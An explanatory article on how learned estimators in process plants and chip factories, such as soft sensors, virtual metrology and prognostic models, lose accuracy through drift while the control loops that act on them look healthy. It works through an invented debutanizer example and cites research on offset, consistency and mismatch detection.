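# Silent degradation of learned estimators in industrial control loops

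## What is a learned estimator, and what reads its output?

A learned estimator is a model, fitted to past data, that computes a quantity nobody is measuring at that moment. Process plants and chip factories use them widely. In a refinery, an estimator computes a product's purity from temperatures and flows. In a chip factory, it may compute the thickness of a newly deposited film from the machine's sensor log, and on a pump, it may use vibration readings to predict how many weeks the bearings have left. Other software often acts on these estimates without a person checking them first. Their accuracy depends on the plant still behaving as it did in the past data, and that behavior can gradually change without any sign on the control-room screen.

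### Why plants estimate instead of measuring

Thermometers, pressure gauges and flow meters are cheap and give a reading every few seconds. Composition is harder to measure because a technician usually has to draw a sample and take it to a laboratory. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual frequency as once per eight-hour shift or once a day. Some plants have shorter intervals, and *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) mentions 30 minutes as a common one.

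An installed analyzer does not always solve the problem, because its results can arrive late. *Soft Sensors for Product Quality Monitoring in Debutanizer Distillation Columns* (Fortuna and Graziani, 2005) presents estimators built to get around the long delay of the column's gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture and measures its components. *Soft sensor design for the optimisation of parallel debutaniser columns* (Küsel, Wiid and Craig, 2020) describes two columns at a plant of the South African company Sasol. The streams that mattered had no analyzer, and laboratory samples were taken three times a week. An estimator could work from the instruments already in place.

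Laboratory results arrive too slowly for a control loop. A loop consists of a measurement, a controller that compares it with a target (the setpoint), and an actuator, usually a valve, that adjusts the process. An oven thermostat runs such a loop. In a distillation column, the tall vessel in which a refinery separates a liquid mixture by boiling point, a typical loop reads the temperature on one of the internal trays and adjusts the reflux, the condensed product that flows back into the top of the column and cools it. The loop repeats every few seconds or every minute. Most controllers also have integral action, which means they keep adjusting until the average gap between reading and setpoint is zero. If the only reading is one laboratory result a day, a disturbance that arrives an hour after the sample goes uncorrected for at least 23 hours. With an estimator in place of the laboratory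 measurement, the loop can run every minute.

### Three kinds of estimator and their consumers

A soft sensor, also called an inferential or virtual sensor, estimates a process quantity, such as product purity, from ordinary readings such as temperatures, pressures and flows. Its consumer, meaning the system that acts on its output, is a controller. The controller may be a single loop like the one above or model predictive control, in which software uses a model of the process to plan several valve moves at once while respecting limits. Küsel and colleagues had model predictive control in mind. Their plant wastes less butane when the columns send as much as possible out of the top, but some pentane goes with it. The butane has a pentane limit, and nothing further down the line can remove the pentane, so the plant is most profitable when it runs just within the limit. No analyzer measures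 the pentane in each column's top stream, so a soft sensor on each column would provide frequent estimates of it.

Virtual metrology is the same idea in chip making, where metrology means measuring wafers. Factories measure only a sample of wafers, because measuring more would require more tools, lengthen processing and greatly increase costs (*Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process*, 2021). For the rest, a model estimates film thickness, etch depth or line width from the machine's sensor log. Orji, Obeng and colleagues, in a white paper for the industry's device roadmap, name cost reduction as the main benefit of these estimates. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that such predictions can feed run-to-run control.

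A run-to-run controller adjusts the recipe (the machine settings, which stay fixed while a wafer is in the machine) between runs. A simple controller models film thickness as *a* + *b* × deposition time and sets the next deposition time to (target − *a*) / *b*. When a thickness for the finished wafer comes in, the controller adjusts *a* partway toward the value that would have explained it. This calculation is the same whether the thickness came from a measuring tool or a model. If the model's estimates are 2 nanometers too low, *a* gradually falls by 2 nanometers, and later wafers come out 2 nanometers too thick.

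A prognostic model predicts when a piece of equipment will fail, or how much useful life it has left, from signals such as vibration, temperature and operating hours. Its output goes to a maintenance scheduler, software that books inspections, orders parts or groups repairs into a planned shutdown. The plant does not have to respond to a prediction within a minute. The true value becomes known only if the part runs to failure or someone opens the machine and looks.

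### How engineers build a soft sensor

*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) uses the example of a column that separates methanol from water. Water has the higher boiling point, so at constant pressure a cooler column top means purer methanol. Operators can therefore infer the composition from the tray temperatures and adjust heating and reflux by hand.

With two components, temperature and pressure together determine the composition, but refinery streams contain more than two. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2021) studies a column at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava that takes in a mixture of nine hydrocarbons. The plant's readings leave too many unknowns to calculate the composition from thermodynamics alone, so engineers fit the relationship between the readings and the composition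 to historical data.

Lawrence and colleagues describe how teams usually build a learned estimator. A team that includes a process engineer, a control engineer and a panel operator (the person at the control-room desk) picks the inputs that ought to matter. They collect historical readings and delete outliers and gaps. They pair each laboratory result with the readings from the same time and discard the unpaired readings. They fit a model on some of the pairs and test it on the others. If the model passes, they run it on live data for a while and compare its output with incoming laboratory results before anyone connects it to a controller.

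The pairing step discards nearly all the rows. *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2023) used two years of one-minute readings from another Slovnaft unit, averaged over half-hours to give 27,324 rows. The laboratory had analyzed the product about once a day, so only 621 rows, one in 44, had a laboratory result. The nine-hydrocarbon column had an even smaller share, with 181 laboratory results for 32,061 rows. These laboratory results are reference measurements, slower and independent values against which engineers check the estimate.

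The model itself is usually a weighted sum:

estimate = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

The x's are readings. Ordinary least squares picks the weights a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on that minimize the sum of the squared differences between estimates and laboratory results. The inputs to the refinery's own soft sensor for the nine-hydrocarbon column are the pressure and temperature at the bottom and the heat the column receives per unit of feed. When inputs rise and fall together, as the temperatures of neighboring trays do, least squares can produce erratic weights. Engineers then often use partial least squares (PLS), which condenses the readings into a few combinations that vary with the laboratory result and fits the regression to those.

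The constant a₀ is also used to correct bias, the average difference between the estimate and the true value. The quickest way to correct bias is to shift a₀ without changing the other weights. In this correction, called a bias update, engineers shift the estimate by its latest error against a reference measurement. Many industrial software packages do this automatically when a laboratory result differs enough from the estimate.

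Neural networks have dominated the research literature since the 1990s, but Kano and Ogawa's *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* found that PLS was popular in industry and that linear regression accounted for most of the soft sensors in their 2009 survey of Japanese companies. They explain that a plant making a product to specification stays within a certain operating range, and a curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range. Linear models are also cheaper to maintain and easier to inspect, and a controller or optimizer can include them in its own calculations. However, nobody knows whether the linear approximation holds outside that range.

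Some recent work in chip making skips the fitting. In *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026) gave TabPFN-3.5, a general-purpose pretrained model, a table of sensor logs and measured results from one process condition. With no training on the task, the model predicted the results for new wafers, and its average error was lower than that of eight other models in all six conditions tested. The table consists of past data, so it can go out of date much as fitted weights can, but Li and colleagues left the effect of drift to future work.

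### A running example

The column described here is invented, and so are its numbers. It is a debutanizer, a distillation column that splits a light feed into liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which leaves at the top, and gasoline, which leaves at the bottom. LPG is mostly propane and butane, whose molecules have three and four carbon atoms. Pentane and its relatives have five, so engineers write them as C5. They are the heavy fraction, and they belong in the gasoline. The LPG may contain at most 2 percent C5 by mass, and the plant aims for 1.5. A technician draws one sample a day, at six in the morning, and the laboratory reports at ten. Every minute, a soft sensor computes a value from the temperatures, in degrees Celsius, of the fifth and tenth trays from the top:

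C5 estimate (%) = 1.5 + 0.20 × (T5 − 62) + 0.05 × (T10 − 75)

The estimate is 1.5 when the trays are at 62 and 75 degrees. If they warm to 63 and 77 degrees, the estimate rises to 1.8, and the controller increases the reflux until it returns to 1.5. The estimator produces 1,440 estimates a day, and the laboratory produces one result.

Real plants look much like this. *Development of Soft Sensors for Debutanizer Product Quality Estimation and Control* (Jerbić, Bolf and Pavelić, 2007) describes a column at the Sisak refinery in Croatia with the same 2 percent limit, one laboratory analysis a day, and a loop that holds the temperature of the fifth tray by adjusting the reflux. Its estimator is a neural network, whereas the one in the invented example is a straight line.

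### Drift and silent degradation

Suppose the engineers fitted the formula to two years of data in which tray 10 never went above 79 degrees. Then the refinery switches to a heavier feed. Tray 10 climbs to 83 degrees, the controller adds reflux, and tray 5 cools to 60. The estimate is still 1.5 (1.5 − 0.4 + 0.4), but that pair of temperatures never occurred in the training data. Input drift is this kind of change in the range or pattern of the readings that the estimator receives. Statisticians call it covariate shift, and Choi and colleagues show it in wafer-processing equipment whose sensor levels creep upward over time. The estimate of 1.5 may still be right, depending on whether the linear relationship holds above 79 degrees, which the engineers can't determine from the old data.

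Suppose the trays are back at 62 and 75 degrees, but the feed has changed in a different way, so that more propane goes out of the top. Propane boils at a lower temperature than butane and lowers the tray temperatures, so it takes more C5 to bring them back up to 62 and 75. The true C5 is now, say, 2.1 percent at readings that used to correspond to 1.5 percent. This change in how the true value depends on the readings is called relationship drift, or concept drift. It can't be detected from the two temperatures alone. Li and colleagues describe an etching line that took on a new product under the same recipe. Processing time, which had been only weakly related to etch depth, became strongly related to it, and the existing model's average error more than quadrupled.

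Silent degradation is growing error that triggers no alarm and is not visible in the signals people normally watch. In the example, a rising propane share might take the true C5 from 1.5 to 2.1 percent over six weeks. The control-room trend shows the estimate, which the controller holds at 1.5 whether or not it is right. The high alarm, set at 1.9, also acts on the estimate, so it stays off. In the early weeks the laboratory reports 1.6, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.7, which look like ordinary scatter in daily samples unless somebody plots them against the estimates. A broken thermometer is much easier to notice. If the tray 5 reading drops to zero, the estimate falls to −10.9 percent, and the operator knows within a minute that something is wrong.

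### A person or a machine at the other end

The same formula can supply a display that people read or a controller that moves a valve. *Cyber-Physical LPG Debutanizer Distillation Columns* presents a model that forecasts the C5 content of a refinery's product to support decisions about how to run the equipment. People who read an estimate can weigh it against whatever else they know. Operators at the Sasol plant did not trust a physical analyzer on the butane product to control the process because its readings were well below the laboratory's, and they could have distrusted an estimate for the same reason.

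A controller treats an estimate of 1.5 as exactly 1.5. It also reacts to features of the estimate that a person reading it would ignore. Mojto and colleagues (2023) discuss soft sensors that switch between two linear models as conditions change. At the switch, the estimate can jump even though the process has not, and a jump that would look like a small step on a chart can make the control unstable.

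A human reader may not catch a bad estimate either. Kano and Ogawa warn that product quality will deteriorate if operators blindly believe a soft sensor's estimates and a control system uses them. Many arrangements also combine human and machine readers. In the routine that Lawrence and colleagues describe, the engineers hand the finished application to the panel operator, who is then in charge of it, but the loop does not wait for the operator. If nobody compares a displayed estimate with anything, then in practice only a machine reads it. The important distinction is whether a person decides anything between the estimate and the action. In the invented column, nobody does between laboratory reports.

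## How can an estimate be wrong while the control loop looks healthy?

When a soft sensor is wrong, a controller that works correctly still steers the column to the wrong composition, and the column misses its target by the size of the sensor's error.

### How the error moves from the screen into the product

Write the estimate as

estimate = true value + error

so that a sensor that reads low has a negative error. With integral action, the average estimate ends up equal to the setpoint. *Physical AI* (2026) attaches two conditions to this: the loop must be stable, and the actuator must have enough range to make the correction. When both hold, putting the setpoint in place of the estimate gives

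true value = setpoint − error

The controller holds the sum of the true value and the error constant, so whatever the error gains, the true value loses.

Suppose the refinery raises the setpoint from 1.5 percent C5 to the 2.0 percent limit because the product goes to a large tank that averages out small swings. It also moves the high alarm from 1.9 to 2.4 percent. The trays settle at 64 and 77 degrees. Over the next six weeks, the thermometer on tray 5 drifts until it reads 3 degrees low. The estimate changes by 0.20 points per degree, so this error makes it 0.6 points too low.

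If the estimate were only displayed, with no controller acting on it, its trend would slide from 2.0 to 1.4 and someone might investigate. With the controller attached, the error grows by about 0.014 points a day, but each time the estimate drops below 2.0, the controller reduces the reflux slightly and the column warms until the estimate returns to 2.0. After six weeks, tray 5 is at 66.6 degrees, though its thermometer shows 63.6, and tray 10 is at 78.6. The formula gives 1.5 + 0.32 + 0.18 = 2.0, but the true C5 content is 2.6 percent. The trend has been flat at 2.0 throughout, and the alarm has stayed off.

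If the thermometer had drifted 3 degrees high instead, the true value would have settled at 1.4 percent. The column would use more reflux than it needs, and some butane that could have gone out with the LPG would stay in the gasoline. Refiners call this giveaway. The customer has no reason to complain about LPG with 1.4 percent C5, and the laboratory result is inside the limit, so an error in this direction can last a long time.

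This can happen even when the estimate doesn't come from a fitted model. In *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer*, Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2026) simulated it with an ordinary current sensor on an electrolyzer, a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Thirty seconds into one run, they added a 2-ampere fault to the sensor reading. The reading kept following its setpoint but the real current did not, so the electrolyzer made less hydrogen than its target.

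Model predictive control does not by itself protect against a wrong estimate. Its standard objective, according to Rawlings's course notes *Tracking, disturbances and zero offset* (2022), is to bring the measured outputs to their targets. A soft sensor's output takes the place of a measurement, and according to King's *Practical Process Control Part 23*, such estimates are often among the variables these controllers hold at target.

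### Why the error costs more near a limit

The refinery's old margin of half a point would have absorbed most of this error. At a setpoint of 1.5, a sensor that reads 0.6 low puts the true value at 2.1, just over the limit. At a setpoint of 2.0, any low reading puts the product out of specification. But the advanced controllers are meant to remove that margin. Weaver, a control engineer at ExxonMobil, describes them as keeping units within quality limits while reducing giveaway, and Küsel and colleagues wanted their soft sensors for the same purpose.

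An optimizer that chooses its own operating point makes matters worse, because it tends to settle where the estimate is too optimistic. Suppose that above 79 degrees, where the training data end, the true effect of tray 10 is 0.15 points per degree instead of 0.05, and that the column earns more when tray 10 is hot. At 83 degrees the estimate is 0.4 points too low, so the optimizer calculates that it can stay within the limit there and runs at that temperature. If the estimate were 0.4 points too high, the optimizer would not run there, and the plant would lose a little profit but make no bad product.

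### The trace in the reflux

The thermometer fault does show in the valve's movements. If each extra tonne of reflux per hour lowers the C5 content by 0.1 points (a process gain of −0.1 points per t/h), the controller must have cut the reflux by 6 t/h, perhaps from 40 to 34, for the C5 to rise by 0.6 points. Anyone can call up that trend, but reflux also changes with the feed rate and when the cooling water warms up in summer, so a decline of 1 t/h per week is hard to distinguish from ordinary swings of several t/h.

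Corominas, Villez and colleagues (2010), in *Performance Evaluation of Fault Detection Methods for Wastewater Treatment Processes*, tested whether sensor faults are easier to detect from the actuator than from the sensor's reading. They simulated a treatment plant in which a control loop adjusted the air supply using a dissolved-oxygen sensor, and made the sensor jump between correct and shifted readings. They then ran five control charts on the data, each of which plots a signal and flags it when it leaves its normal band. The charts detected the shift better from the airflow than from the oxygen reading.

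Ait Ziane and colleagues use this trace to correct the sensor's reading. In steady state, their control input is proportional to the true current, whatever the sensor shows. They take that ratio from a healthy period, adjust it for the supply voltage, which they assume is known, and treat any remaining discrepancy as the sensor's error. They then subtract that error from the signal the controller acts on. In their simulations, the real current returned to its setpoint. The method is attractive for a device where one known voltage accounts for most of the variation, but it would be harder to apply to a refinery column, where nobody measures the feed's composition.

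Relationship drift may not move the reflux at all. If a change in the feed raises the true C5 by 0.6 points but leaves both tray temperatures unchanged, the estimate stays at 2.0 and the reflux at 40 t/h, so the drift appears in neither trend.

Actuator limits can expose part of the error, because they can leave the controller without enough range to bring the estimate back to its setpoint. If engineers set a minimum reflux of 37 t/h, the thermometer fault can lower the reflux by only 3 t/h. The true C5 then stops at 2.3 percent and the estimate stays at 1.7 percent, visibly below its setpoint by half of the error. The same minimum also blocks legitimate cuts in reflux.

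In *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations*, Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021) studied such limits by simulating part of Stockholm's Henriksdal wastewater plant. One controller uses an ammonium reading to set the oxygen target for the controllers that supply air, within limits of 1.0 and 3.8 milligrams per liter. They tested 57 combinations of biased sensors and inflow patterns. An ammonium sensor that read 1 milligram per liter low, a solids sensor that read 500 milligrams per liter low, and variation in the inflow cut the energy efficiency of ammonium removal by between 7 and 25 percent. Whether a bias did harm or good depended on its sign and on the goal being considered. They conclude that engineers can avoid part of the damage if they know which way a sensor tends to drift and choose the limits accordingly.

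### Offset in inferential control

Control engineers have known about this problem for decades. They call control on an estimate "inferential control", and the lasting gap between the true value and the setpoint "steady-state offset". The size of the gap follows from four numbers. Let one extra t/h of reflux change the true C5 by *g* and the estimate by *h*. Let a disturbance, with the reflux held still, change the true C5 by *D* and the estimate by *E*. The controller brings the estimate back by moving the reflux by −*E*/*h*, and the true value ends up

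*D* − *g* × *E*/*h*

away from its setpoint. Pannocchia, Leoni and Brambilla (2004), in *A Critical Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Property Estimators in Inferential Control*, derive the general version, with matrices, for several products and several valves at once.

The feed change that did not affect the temperatures has *E* = 0, so the whole 0.6 points remains. Suppose instead that an estimator captures only half of every change. The disturbance raises the true C5 by 0.6 and the estimate by 0.3, and each extra t/h of reflux lowers them by 0.1 and 0.05. The controller adds 0.3/0.05 = 6 t/h, which lowers the true C5 by 0.6 and leaves no offset. The loop rejects the disturbance completely, even though the estimator would look poor on a chart of estimates against laboratory results and a setpoint change would move the true C5 twice as far as intended.

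An estimator that fits past data well does not necessarily give a small offset. Pannocchia and Brambilla (2003), in *Consistency of property estimators in distillation column control*, introduced the term "consistent" for an estimator that gives a low steady-state offset in the loop that uses it. The 2004 paper compares fit and consistency on a simulated column with 60 stages and six hydrocarbons, where the top product should contain 0.5 mole percent of the main heavy impurity. Each estimator used the condenser pressure and one tray temperature. The researchers chose the tray for either the best fit or the best consistency, then applied disturbances in feed rate, feed composition and pressure.

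| Estimator | Tray | Share of variation explained | Average offset (mole percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no composition control | – | – | 1.99 |
| Linear, best fit | 10 | 57.3% | 0.54 |
| Linear, most consistent | 15 | 53.2% | 0.37 |
| Nonlinear, best fit | 5 | 99.1% | 0.15 |
| Nonlinear, most consistent | 7 | 98.6% | 0.10 |

In both pairs, the estimator with the slightly worse fit left about a third less offset. Some individual offsets were much larger than the averages. After an 8 percent drop in pressure, the linear estimator with the best fit left an offset of 3.4 percentage points, so the true impurity was about 3.9 percent while the estimate was 0.5 percent.

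An estimator can fit its data well and still lead to very poor control. In *Estimator Design with PLS Model for Consistent Control of Refinery Main Fractionators*, Pastore, Brambilla and Pannocchia (2003) simulated the column that makes the first separation of crude oil. For each disturbance, they calculated the ratio of how far an estimator would move each actuator to how far the actuator should move, which is ideally 1. Estimators that used three temperatures as inputs explained 92 percent of the variation in one product's boiling range and 97 percent in another's. After a change in feed rate, however, their ratios were 3.4, 12, 55 and −255, where the negative sign means the actuator would move in the wrong direction. Adding the column pressure and the ratio of liquid to vapor inside the column as inputs changed the four ratios to 0.98, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.48. Some other disturbances still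 gave poor ratios, including a few with the wrong sign.

Choosing the inputs therefore matters more than refining the weights. With a single temperature as input, the weight does not matter for disturbances, because it appears in both *E* and *h* and cancels. The controller holds that temperature constant. If a constant temperature stops meaning a constant composition, refitting the weight will not help, but a bias update still can, because it changes the temperature the controller aims for.

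Zhang (2001), in *Inferential Feedback Control of Distillation Composition based on PCR and PLS Models*, fitted soft sensors to all ten tray temperatures of a simulated column that separates methanol from water. Control based on these estimates was much better than control based on a slow analyzer or a single tray temperature. But when the setpoints moved and the feed changed, the estimates became biased and the true compositions settled off target. The PCR and PLS models both work on deviations from averages taken from the training data. Zhang removed the offset with software that detects when the column has reached a new steady state and replaces the old temperature and composition averages with new ones. The new composition average has to come from an analyzer, so the method corrects the estimate only as often as the analyzer measures the true composition.

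The more recent *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) proposes correcting the soft sensor's estimate without changing the sensor itself. Its method uses a large language model to infer the probable cause of the current error, such as a biased instrument or a change in load, and makes a smaller correction, or none, when the evidence conflicts. Longer tests in closed-loop production have not yet been done.

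Some bad estimates can make the loop unstable, which operators notice. Pannocchia and colleagues found that the impurity estimate from one of their nonlinear estimators fell as the tray cooled to about 73.8 degrees, then rose with further cooling. If the impurity setpoint were low enough, the controller would cool the tray past that point and keep cooling as the estimate rose, which can make the loop unstable. The straight-line formulas common in industry avoid this problem because their estimates cannot reverse direction, but their errors are therefore more likely to go unnoticed.

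### Tight control leaves little data for checking

A successful loop also damages the evidence that engineers would use to check it. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 21*, recommends judging a soft sensor by a performance index that compares the spread of its errors with the spread of the property itself:

index = 1 − (spread of errors / spread of property)²

Suppose the column's C5 content has a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The index is 0.75. The refinery then connects the controller, which halves the standard deviation of C5 to 0.2. The index drops to 0, the value for a useless sensor, although the sensor is as good as before. King's solution is to keep using the C5 standard deviation from before the controller went into service.

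R², a popular correlation measure, has a related weakness. If control is perfect, the estimate stays at the setpoint of 2.0, so a chart of laboratory results against estimates is a vertical line of points and shows no correlation, whether the sensor is good or bad. R² also ignores a constant error, so King calls it a measure of precision, not accuracy. The difference between the laboratory result and the setpoint remains useful, because in a perfectly controlled loop it equals the estimate's error with the sign reversed.

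Engineers who want to refit the sensor face the same shortage, and published advice differs on how to get around it. Kresta, Marlin and MacGregor (1994), in *Development of inferential process models using PLS*, argue that data from a column without feedback are usually unsuitable for building a sensor meant for control, because the data should come from a feedback scheme as close as possible to the final one. Pannocchia and colleagues used data without feedback. They accept data from a column under temperature control only if the controlled tray is itself a consistent input and someone also varies the temperature setpoint, since otherwise all the data sit at about the same temperature. These objections are compatible because feedback changes which readings move together. A model fitted to data without feedback can therefore learn the wrong pattern, but data collected under feedback contain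 hardly any movement from which to learn the right one. Deliberately moving the setpoint under feedback provides both the right pattern and the movement, but it disturbs the product.

### A mismatch index for soft-sensor loops

Zhai and Shardt, in *Performance-Based Plant-Model-Mismatch Detection in Soft-Sensor Control Loops* (2024), tried to detect a deteriorating sensor from the behavior of the loop. They look for plant-model mismatch, a difference between how the model and the plant respond. The idea comes from small-gain theory, which can be illustrated by a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and plays it again. The sound dies away if each round trip weakens it and builds to a howl if each trip strengthens it.

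Zhai and Shardt treat the mismatch as an extra component attached to the healthy loop and ask how much a signal can grow on one trip through both:

index = largest amplification, at any frequency, of (mismatch × healthy loop)

The index is 0 when there is no mismatch, and the loop is guaranteed to remain stable while the index is below 1. Engineers can't observe the mismatch directly, so the method runs a copy of the original model beside the sensor and records the residual, which is the difference between their outputs. It then estimates from a window of recent data how strongly the residual responds to setpoint changes. The engineers choose a limit *c* for the index, and the alarm goes off when this estimate exceeds *c*/√(1 − *c*²).

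The main test used a simulated chemical reactor with *c* = 0.74, which puts the alarm threshold at 1.1. The mismatch began at 6,000 seconds and the alarm came at 6,800. When Zhai and Shardt added an impulse disturbance between 6,500 and 7,500 seconds, the alarm came about 100 seconds earlier. When they then weakened the sensor's bias update to apply only 0.7 of the correction at each step, the alarm time changed. They interpret this as showing that the loop is more sensitive to mismatch with the full update. This is awkward for a plant because the delay before an alarm depends on a setting that engineers choose for other reasons.

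The method assumes that the sensor is linear and does not change over time apart from the mismatch. It also assumes that the setpoint is persistently excited, meaning it varies in enough ways to reveal how the loop responds. The setpoint is random in the paper's numerical example, but on the invented column it has been 2.0 for six weeks. The calculation inverts a matrix made from the setpoint's recent history, and that matrix has no inverse if the setpoint never moves. The index is therefore hardest to compute on a steady loop, where an error can go unnoticed longest.

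The index also can't show whether the product is on target, because it measures only changes in how the model responds. A thermometer that reads a constant 3 degrees low adds 0.6 points of C5 to the LPG, but it doesn't change the model's responses, so by definition it doesn't affect the index.

Zhai and Shardt's 2025 follow-up, *Performance Change Recovery in Soft-Sensor Control Loops*, uses the index to trigger repair. The method recalculates the controller to cancel the effect of the mismatch. It leaves the sensor unchanged because, they argue, updating it with bad data makes it worse. In a simulation of three connected water tanks, a mismatch that began growing at 3,000 seconds reached the unacceptable level at about 7,000 seconds, and performance was back to normal at about 7,800. The method still assumes linearity and a moving setpoint, and it covers only sensors built from physical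 equations, so it does not yet apply to the fitted models used in most plants.

Both simulations create the mismatch by altering the sensor's model while the plant stays the same. Drift in a real plant usually happens because the process changes while the model stays fixed. In the follow-up, the sensor computes its output from the controller's signal, and the version that recovered fastest compares that output only with a copy of the original model. If the tanks changed but the sensor's model did not, the two would still agree and the residual would stay at zero. The other version compares the sensor's output with the real water level, but it took about 400 seconds longer to recover and needs the measurement that a soft sensor is meant to replace.

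## Why do estimators go out of date, and how quickly?

In a working plant, the model usually stays fixed while the process, the instruments, or the way people run the plant changes. Some of these changes produce unusual readings (input drift), some change the true value that corresponds to a given set of readings (relationship drift), and many do both.

| What changes | Input drift | Relationship drift | Pace |
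|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst ages or pipes foul | Yes, once operators compensate | Yes | Slow, with an abrupt reset at replacement or cleaning |
| Feedstock | Usually | Often | Abrupt; recurring if the plant alternates between feeds |
| Instrument drifts | Yes | Yes | Slow |
| Instrument recalibrated or replaced | Yes | Yes | Abrupt |
| New product grade, feed rate or pressure | Yes | Sometimes | Abrupt; recurring if grades repeat |
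| New controller | Yes | Yes, for inputs that followed the operators' habits | Abrupt and usually permanent |

### Changes in the process

Kaneko and Funatsu (2015), in *Ensemble Locally-Weighted Partial Least Squares Model and Its Application to Industrial Plants*, name three process changes that increase soft-sensor errors: catalysts lose performance, raw materials change and pipes foul. Catalysts, which speed up chemical reactions, usually lose activity over months of use. At the same temperature, an old catalyst converts less of the feed than a fresh one, so the same sensor readings correspond to a less pure product. Operators often raise the temperature to compensate, which may push the readings above the range of the training data. Fresh catalyst reverses both effects at once, and the cycle starts again. Fouling, the build-up of deposits inside pipes and heat exchangers, follows a similar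 cycle between cleanings.

Similar changes happen in oil wells over a longer period. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland, 2022) studies virtual flow meters, soft sensors that compute a well's total flow of oil, gas and water from pressures, temperatures and the opening of a valve called the choke. Over months or years, the reservoir empties, its pressure falls, and engineers open the choke further to keep production steady, so the readings move away from the training data. Sand can also wear the equipment, so the same readings correspond to a different flow.

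Hotvedt and colleagues believe that input drift accounts for most of the change in wells, but they warn that it is hard to separate from relationship drift. Either can change the measured flow by the same amount, so it is impossible to tell from the flow alone which happened.

Funatsu (2016), in *Soft Sensor*, classifies degradation by what changes and how fast. The true values can shift, the readings can shift, or the slope relating them can change, and each of these can happen gradually, rapidly or abruptly. For a linear sensor, a fixed shift in either the true values or the readings produces a constant error, which a bias update removes. A change of slope is harder to correct because the error varies with the reading. Suppose each degree on tray 5 of the invented column now adds 0.30 points of C5 instead of 0.20. If the estimate is still right at 62 degrees, it is 0.4 points too low at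 66, and a bias update made at 66 degrees would make it 0.4 points too high at 62.

Slow changes seldom show up in the data engineers use to build the model. *Staying Alive* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The training record may be short compared with the time the change takes, and the change within that record may be smaller than the measurement noise. Often nobody measures the drifting quantity, such as the thickness of a deposit, so engineers can't add it to the model as an input.

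On the invented column, suppose fouling raises the true C5 by 0.05 points a year at the same tray temperatures. Over the two years of training data, the rise is 0.1 points, too small to see in the scatter of the laboratory results. The fit averages over those two years, so the estimate is already 0.05 points too low when the team installs it, and 0.3 points too low five years later. The fitting was done correctly, and a test on held-out data from the same two years would not have revealed the error.

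### Changes in the instruments

A drifting thermometer on tray 5 changes both the readings and how they relate to the C5 content, as the six-week example showed. Repairing an instrument can do the same and make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the thermometer had read 1 degree low throughout the two training years. Least squares would have compensated for that error in the constant a₀, so the estimates would have been right. A technician then recalibrates the thermometer, its reading rises from 62 to 63 degrees, and the estimate rises by 0.2 points although nothing in the column has changed. The controller adds reflux to bring the estimate down, and the true C5 content settles 0.2 points below its target. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* lists equipment maintenance alongside sensor drift as a cause of biased estimates, and states that new samples, laboratory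 analysis and retraining can take hours or days.

*Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms* (2025) follows the drift of cheap carbon dioxide sensors at Cape Point in South Africa. The researchers trained machine-learning models to correct the sensors' readings, then compared the results with reference values from March to October 2023. The corrected readings were still much more accurate than the raw ones, but less accurate than in the earlier tests. The researchers attribute the decline to the time that had passed since calibration. Seasonal weather may also have contributed, since the record covers only part of one year.

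### Changes in the way people run the plant

An estimator can also go out of date suddenly when someone decides to change how the plant runs. Kano and Ogawa describe an ethylene plant of the Japanese company Showa Denko where a soft sensor became biased after a change in compressor pressure, even though its model was refitted every day. Introducing a new product can have the same effect, as on the etching line described earlier.

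A new controller causes a less obvious problem when a reading tracks the product's composition only because of how operators respond to it. Suppose the LPG from the invented column feeds a second column, and operators give the second column more steam whenever the laboratory reports a heavy product. In the historical data, that steam flow rises and falls with the LPG's C5 content, so a fitting program may select it as an input even though it has no influence on the C5 content. When the refinery automates the second column, its steam starts to follow a different rule, and the soft sensor's weight on it becomes wrong.

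### What Japanese engineers reported in 2009

Kano and Ogawa's 2009 survey describes the practice of that time and tallies how engineers ranked these problems. A task force of 32 industrial engineers and 12 university researchers was then working on process control under a committee of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Control engineers at the committee's member companies received a questionnaire about how many soft sensors they had, on which processes, how they had built them, and what problems remained.

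The answers covered 439 soft sensors, of which 331 were for distillation, 86 for chemical reactions and 20 for polymerization. Engineers had built 293 with ordinary multiple regression and 93 with PLS, and only 3 were neural networks. The most common problem, with 29 percent of the answers, was loss of accuracy as the characteristics of the process changed. Next came the effort of collecting data, with 22 percent, and of modeling, with 14 percent. Changed operating conditions and the difficulty of judging whether an estimate was reliable each accounted for 7 percent.

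These percentages probably come from only 14 answers. Of the 19 respondents who answered a separate question about how widely they used soft sensors, 14 used any, and the published percentages match 14 answers almost exactly. If so, 29 percent means four respondents and 7 percent means one. The ranking also counts a company with two soft sensors the same as a company with a hundred, and it covers only chemical and refining companies in one country. It doesn't measure error, and engineers can only complain about deterioration they have noticed, so a survey like this is a poor way to count silent degradation.

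The same questionnaire covered model predictive control, for which companies reported 305 applications. Of the answers about maintenance problems, 44 percent named the transfer of engineering know-how and 33 percent named the response to deteriorating performance. Kano and Ogawa connect the know-how problem to a shortage of process control engineers, at a time when many skilled operators in Japan were also nearing retirement. An old model can stay in service after it has gone wrong because the person who understood it may have left. These answers concern controllers, though, and the same companies might have answered differently about soft sensors.

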